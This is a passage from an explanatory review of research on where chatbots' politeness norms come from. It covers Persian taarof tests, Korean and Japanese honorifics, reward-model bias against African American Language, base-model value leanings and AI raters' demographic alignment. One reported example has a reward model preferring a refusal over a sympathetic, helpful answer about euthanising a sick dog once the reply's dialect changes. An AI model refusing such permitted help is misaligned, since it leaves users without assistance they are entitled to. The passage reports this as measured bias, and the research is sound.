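Even native speakers departed from the expected answer nearly one time in five, so the norm is not perfectly uniform.

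Polite Guard, a program that classifies text by politeness, labelled 84.5% of the replies from Meta's Llama 3 "polite" or "somewhat polite", but only 41.7% of the same replies met the Persian norm. So at least 42.8% of the replies were polite by the program's standard but broke the Persian norm. Typical mistakes were accepting an offer at once and making a request directly. A developer who checked a model's politeness with this program would see little wrong, and a reward model trained on similar judgments would reward these mistakes.

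Llama 3 scored almost the same as the non-Iranian participants, but non-Iranian raters may not be the reason. Anyone who doesn't know about taarof will accept the free ride, and a model trained only on English text, with no raters, might too.

The models had learned something about taarof. When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 37% to 69% and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. The English versions were already explicitly set in Iran, so the gain came from the change of language. Some correct answers were given for poor reasons. GPT-4o scored higher when the user was a woman (44%) than when the user was a man (31%), and in one case its reason for paying the bill was that men customarily pay.

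Models can learn the convention from little data. On a held-out test set, Llama 3 scored 37% when taarof was called for. Adding 12 worked examples to the prompt raised this to 58%, and DPO training on 532 examples raised it to 79%, close to the native speakers' score. The researchers built the training examples around the norms they had written down. The trained model also did slightly better when taarof was out of place (19 of 27 scenarios, up from 17), so it had not simply learned to refuse everything.

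All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The scenarios also cast the model as a passenger, an employee or a grandchild, roles a chatbot doesn't have when it speaks as itself. An Iranian student who asks it for help after failing an anatomy exam presumably doesn't want it to decline before helping, so these scores may be a poor measure of the manners Iranians want from a chatbot in ordinary use.

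### Honorifics in Japanese and Korean

Difficulties with honorifics are harder to avoid because Japanese and Korean verbs normally carry a level of politeness. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) cites research in which English-to-Japanese translation systems often sound too casual or misuse honorific speech. English verbs have no such forms, so the system has to infer from context who is speaking to whom.

*Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) includes a test of whether models can choose a suitable register. In one example, a junior employee addresses a client's senior manager, and the model must complete the sentence with the right verb form. The four wrong answers have the same meaning as the right one but an unsuitable register, so the model can't choose by meaning alone. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

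*LoCar* (2026), which evaluates Korean-speaking assistants for cars, found that AI judges often confused two polite styles, *haeyo* and the more formal *hapsyo*. Their agreement with human judges on honorifics rose from 0.69 to 0.94 after the researchers added a simple program that checks how each sentence ends. Without that check, an AI judge choosing between two Korean replies that differ only in these endings might do little better than guess, and a model trained on its choices would learn little about which ending to use.

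### Reward models and African American Language

Tests of finished models combine the effects of every stage of training. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) instead tested 17 reward models directly. They compared standard American English, which they call White Mainstream English, with African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the US and Canada speak. Dialect is different from politeness, but people who don't speak African American Language often hear it as offensive, and raters who hear it that way could pass their reaction on to the reward models.

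The researchers took 1,843 messages, each with a chosen and a rejected reply, and used software to convert them according to rules of grammar and sound. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The reward models scored the chosen reply higher in about 78% of the standard pairs and 74% of the converted ones. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

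All 17 also scored standard replies higher than converted versions of the same replies, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. When the user's message was in African American Language, they still scored standard replies higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations.

In one of the paper's examples, the user's message was "Where can I euthanize my sick dog?" When the replies were in standard English, a reward model scored a sympathetic answer that recommended seeing a vet above a refusal to help. When the software converted the replies to another dialect but left the message unchanged, the reward model scored the refusal higher. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often a change of dialect leads to a higher score for the less sympathetic reply.

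The results were much more mixed for 2,365 pairs of texts in which people, not software, had written both versions. Six reward models gave the standard versions higher scores, nine gave the African American Language versions higher scores, and two showed no clear difference. The converted replies may have scored badly partly because they read oddly. Speakers of the dialect rated the output of the software that changes spellings to reflect pronunciation only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. However, the human-written texts were mostly social media posts, and the reward models scored them without any message to answer, so this test is further from what reward models normally do.

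A higher score for standard English may also suit some speakers of African American Language. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which these speakers found a chatbot that used their dialect less trustworthy, and less appropriate to its role, than one that used standard English. Speakers may still want a chatbot to understand their dialect.

Mire and colleagues think that part of the drop in accuracy may occur because the datasets used to train reward models contain little African American Language. This could happen without biased raters, since even raters with no prejudice against the dialect could not teach a reward model to judge text they never saw. They also cite research in which preference training affected several dialects of English around the world unequally, which again raises the question of whether the raters or the texts were responsible.

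### The same ratings on different base models

A reward model usually starts as a language model, so it may favour some responses before it learns from any ratings. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using 10 reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama.

The method has a reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to forms of "Love", and the Llama version to forms of "Freedom".

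To see whether this was part of a pattern, the researchers used 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing instead of the greatest. They compared words about communion, or relationships with others ("love", "friends"), with words about agency, or individual achievement ("success", "skills"). For the greatest thing, reward models based on Gemma ranked communion words higher and agency words lower than those based on Llama did. These differences reversed for the worst thing. They were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

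Communion words still ranked high in both families. The 10 highest-scoring answers included an average of 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama.

The researchers then looked at the language models themselves, including versions that had only been through pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The same difference was already there. To find the words that most distinguished two models, they gave each word a score:

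score = ½ × (p + q) × log(q / p)

Here p is the probability that Gemma gives the word as an answer, and q is the probability that Llama does. If Gemma answers "Freedom" 20% of the time and Llama 60%, the score is 0.4 × log 3, or 0.44. A word that Llama uses once in a million answers and Gemma once in three million has the same ratio, but its score is almost zero, so words that both models almost never use don't distort the comparison. With the actual probabilities for one pair of models, "Freedom" scored 0.50 and "Love" −0.39. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models the researchers tried.

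When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on both base models with identical data, the difference appeared again and lasted. People's ratings therefore don't fully determine what a reward model scores highly.

None of this measures tone. A model could give the student who failed an exam either a plain reply or a kind one, whether it ranks "love" above "freedom" or the reverse. But if a leaning towards communion can persist through training on ratings, a leaning towards warm wording might too.

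The base model can also affect manner at the next stage, when the developer trains a language model to get high scores. In the worked example with a 52% to 48% split, the reward for warm replies was slightly higher, by 0.08. With λ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a warm reply by e^0.8, or about 2.2. The final share of warm replies therefore depends heavily on how often the model wrote them before this training.

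| Warm replies before training | Warm replies after training |
|---|---|
| 20% | 36% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 80% | 90% |

The raters and reward model are the same in all three rows, but someone who saw only the finished models might guess that the first had learned from reserved people and the last from effusive ones.

### What reward models keep from each rating

Even the part of a reward model that comes from ratings may not closely reflect the raters' taste in manners. Verhoeven and colleagues found that one of the strongest influences on their reward models, which were trained on PRISM, was which of the 21 language models had written a reply. The reward models were never given this information, so they must have picked it up from each language model's style.

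PRISM's participants liked some of the 21 models more than others, so recognising a popular model's style helps a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model may therefore learn to favour everything typical of a popular model, including a manner that its users merely tolerated. If people liked a model for its accurate answers and it happened to be formal, the reward model could learn to reward formality.

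Verhoeven and colleagues also argue that the reward models memorised the wrong pairs. They measured memorisation by comparing how confidently a reward model predicted a participant's choice when the pair was in its training data and when it was not. Training on a pair raised this confidence most when the participant had scored the two replies far apart. The researchers argue that a good reward model would instead learn general rules for such easy cases and memorise only close or controversial ones. Two replies that give the same advice with different manners would often be a close case, so the results suggest that reward models may be worst at learning the distinctions on which polite people disagree.

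### AI raters and POPQUORN's emails

Developers can also replace the pool of people who rate responses with a single language model, which is faster and cheaper. If the model's ratings reflect one group's idea of politeness, every label could be skewed toward that group. Three studies compared AI ratings of POPQUORN's office emails with the dataset's human ratings.

*Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023) compared nine language models' scores for each email with the average score from each group of raters. All nine models' scores were closer to those of White raters than to those of Black or Asian raters, and seven models' scores were closer to women's than to men's.

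The racial result may reflect only the sizes of the groups, and the same may be true of the correlations for POPQUORN's offensive comments. An email would typically have about five White raters and one Black rater. Suppose everyone's ratings of an email scatter around 3 with a standard deviation of 1, whatever the rater's race, and the AI also gives it 3. A single rating would differ from the AI's by 0.80 on average, but the mean of five ratings would differ by only 0.36. The AI would then seem to agree more with White raters even though the groups judge the email identically. Group size can't explain the result for women, since the numbers of men and women were similar.

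*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* avoids this problem by comparing AI scores with each email's three individual ratings and allowing for differences between raters. Scores from GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude were further from Black raters' scores than from White raters' by 0.14 and 0.15 points on the five-point scale. Neither model was clearly further from Asian raters or closer to one gender, and age made no difference. Both were further from people who had not finished high school, by 0.34 to 0.57 points in most comparisons, but those people supplied only 76 of the 11,151 ratings.

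The difference for Black raters might reflect a shift in their scores overall, since Black raters in POPQUORN gave somewhat higher politeness scores than others. If the two AI systems tended to score emails lower than people did, they would be furthest from the group that scored highest, even if both ranked the emails in the same order. This is a guess, because the study reports the size of the gaps but not their direction.

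*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* counted how often three other models gave exactly the same score as a human rater. On politeness, the models tended to agree more with White and college-educated raters, although not all differences were statistically significant. On one set of toxicity ratings, they agreed more with raters who were not White. Across all four tasks, the estimated chance of agreeing with any group was between 46% and 55%. The best predictor of whether a model agreed with a rater was how much the raters disagreed with each other about the text.

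These studies give little support to the idea that AI raters apply White Americans' standards of politeness, but they suggest that AI raters won't reproduce different groups' standards when asked. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how polite a Black person would find an email, the answers moved further from Black raters' scores. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, describing the rater's age, race and job changed the AI's politeness scores, but irrelevant details such as a star sign and house number could change them by a similar amount.

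An AI rater can also remove disagreement that a human pool would have recorded. If it has correctly learned that 52% of people prefer the warm reply, it may choose that reply every time, which would exaggerate the preference much as majority voting does.

None of the three studies tested which chatbot replies an AI rater would choose, or whether its choices would suit people in Germany or Japan.

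### Four sources of a model's manners

Pretraining text, written guidelines, human raters and AI raters could each explain why a chatbot sounds as it does. Each explanation leads to a different prediction about what would change the chatbot's manner.

| Main source | Its manner should change with | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The base model | Gemma and Llama reward models kept different leanings after training on the same data |
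| Written guidelines | The developer's instructions, whoever does the rating | Training on written norms raised Llama 3's taarof score from 37% to 79% |
| Human raters | The people in the rater pool | Models trained on different US and German participants' ratings differed modestly in emotional awareness |
| AI raters | The model that does the rating | AI judges confused two levels of Korean politeness |

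Christian and colleagues most clearly separate the influence of the base model from that of the ratings, because they changed the base model and kept the ratings the same. Ali and colleagues did the reverse in their fine-tuning experiments, changing the raters while using the same base models. The two results can't be compared directly, since one concerns single words about values and the other concerns emotional awareness in whole responses. To compare the two influences, researchers would need to train several base models on each of several groups' ratings and measure the same aspect of manner each time.

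The taarof results are harder to attribute. The models did better with Persian messages, which suggests that they had learned the convention from Persian text, but developers may also have trained them on rated conversations in Persian. Any of the four sources could explain the failure with English messages. English pretraining text would favour a grateful acceptance, and so would guidelines that ask for direct answers, raters who had never heard of taarof, and AI raters with the same blind spot as Polite Guard.

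The training experiment shows that written norms can strongly affect manner. The researchers decided what a proper reply was, and a few hundred examples were enough to teach it to the model. GPT-4 also judged taarof well when it was given the expected behaviour. An AI rater with explicit instructions may therefore follow the standards of whoever wrote them.

Human and AI raters sometimes have the same preferences, which makes their effects hard to distinguish. Cheng and colleagues, for example, found that both tended to prefer less human-like replies, so a chatbot could have learned an impersonal tone from either. The AI rater may have learned the preference from people, since developers often train language models on human ratings before using them as judges.

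Outsiders could narrow down the possibilities if they knew who had rated a model's responses. Mire and colleagues write that little is known about the raters behind most reward datasets beyond what appears in limited documentation of open datasets, some technical reports and general surveys of online workers. The training texts were public, so they could measure how much African American Language the texts contained, but they could not check whether the reward models with the largest gaps had learned from the least diverse raters.

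Even complete information about the raters would not show whether a chatbot's manners came from them or from pretraining text from the same country. A stronger test would examine a chatbot whose raters came mostly from a country that supplied little of its pretraining text. If the chatbot had that country's manners even when users wrote in English, and its developer had not asked for them, the raters would be the most likely source.
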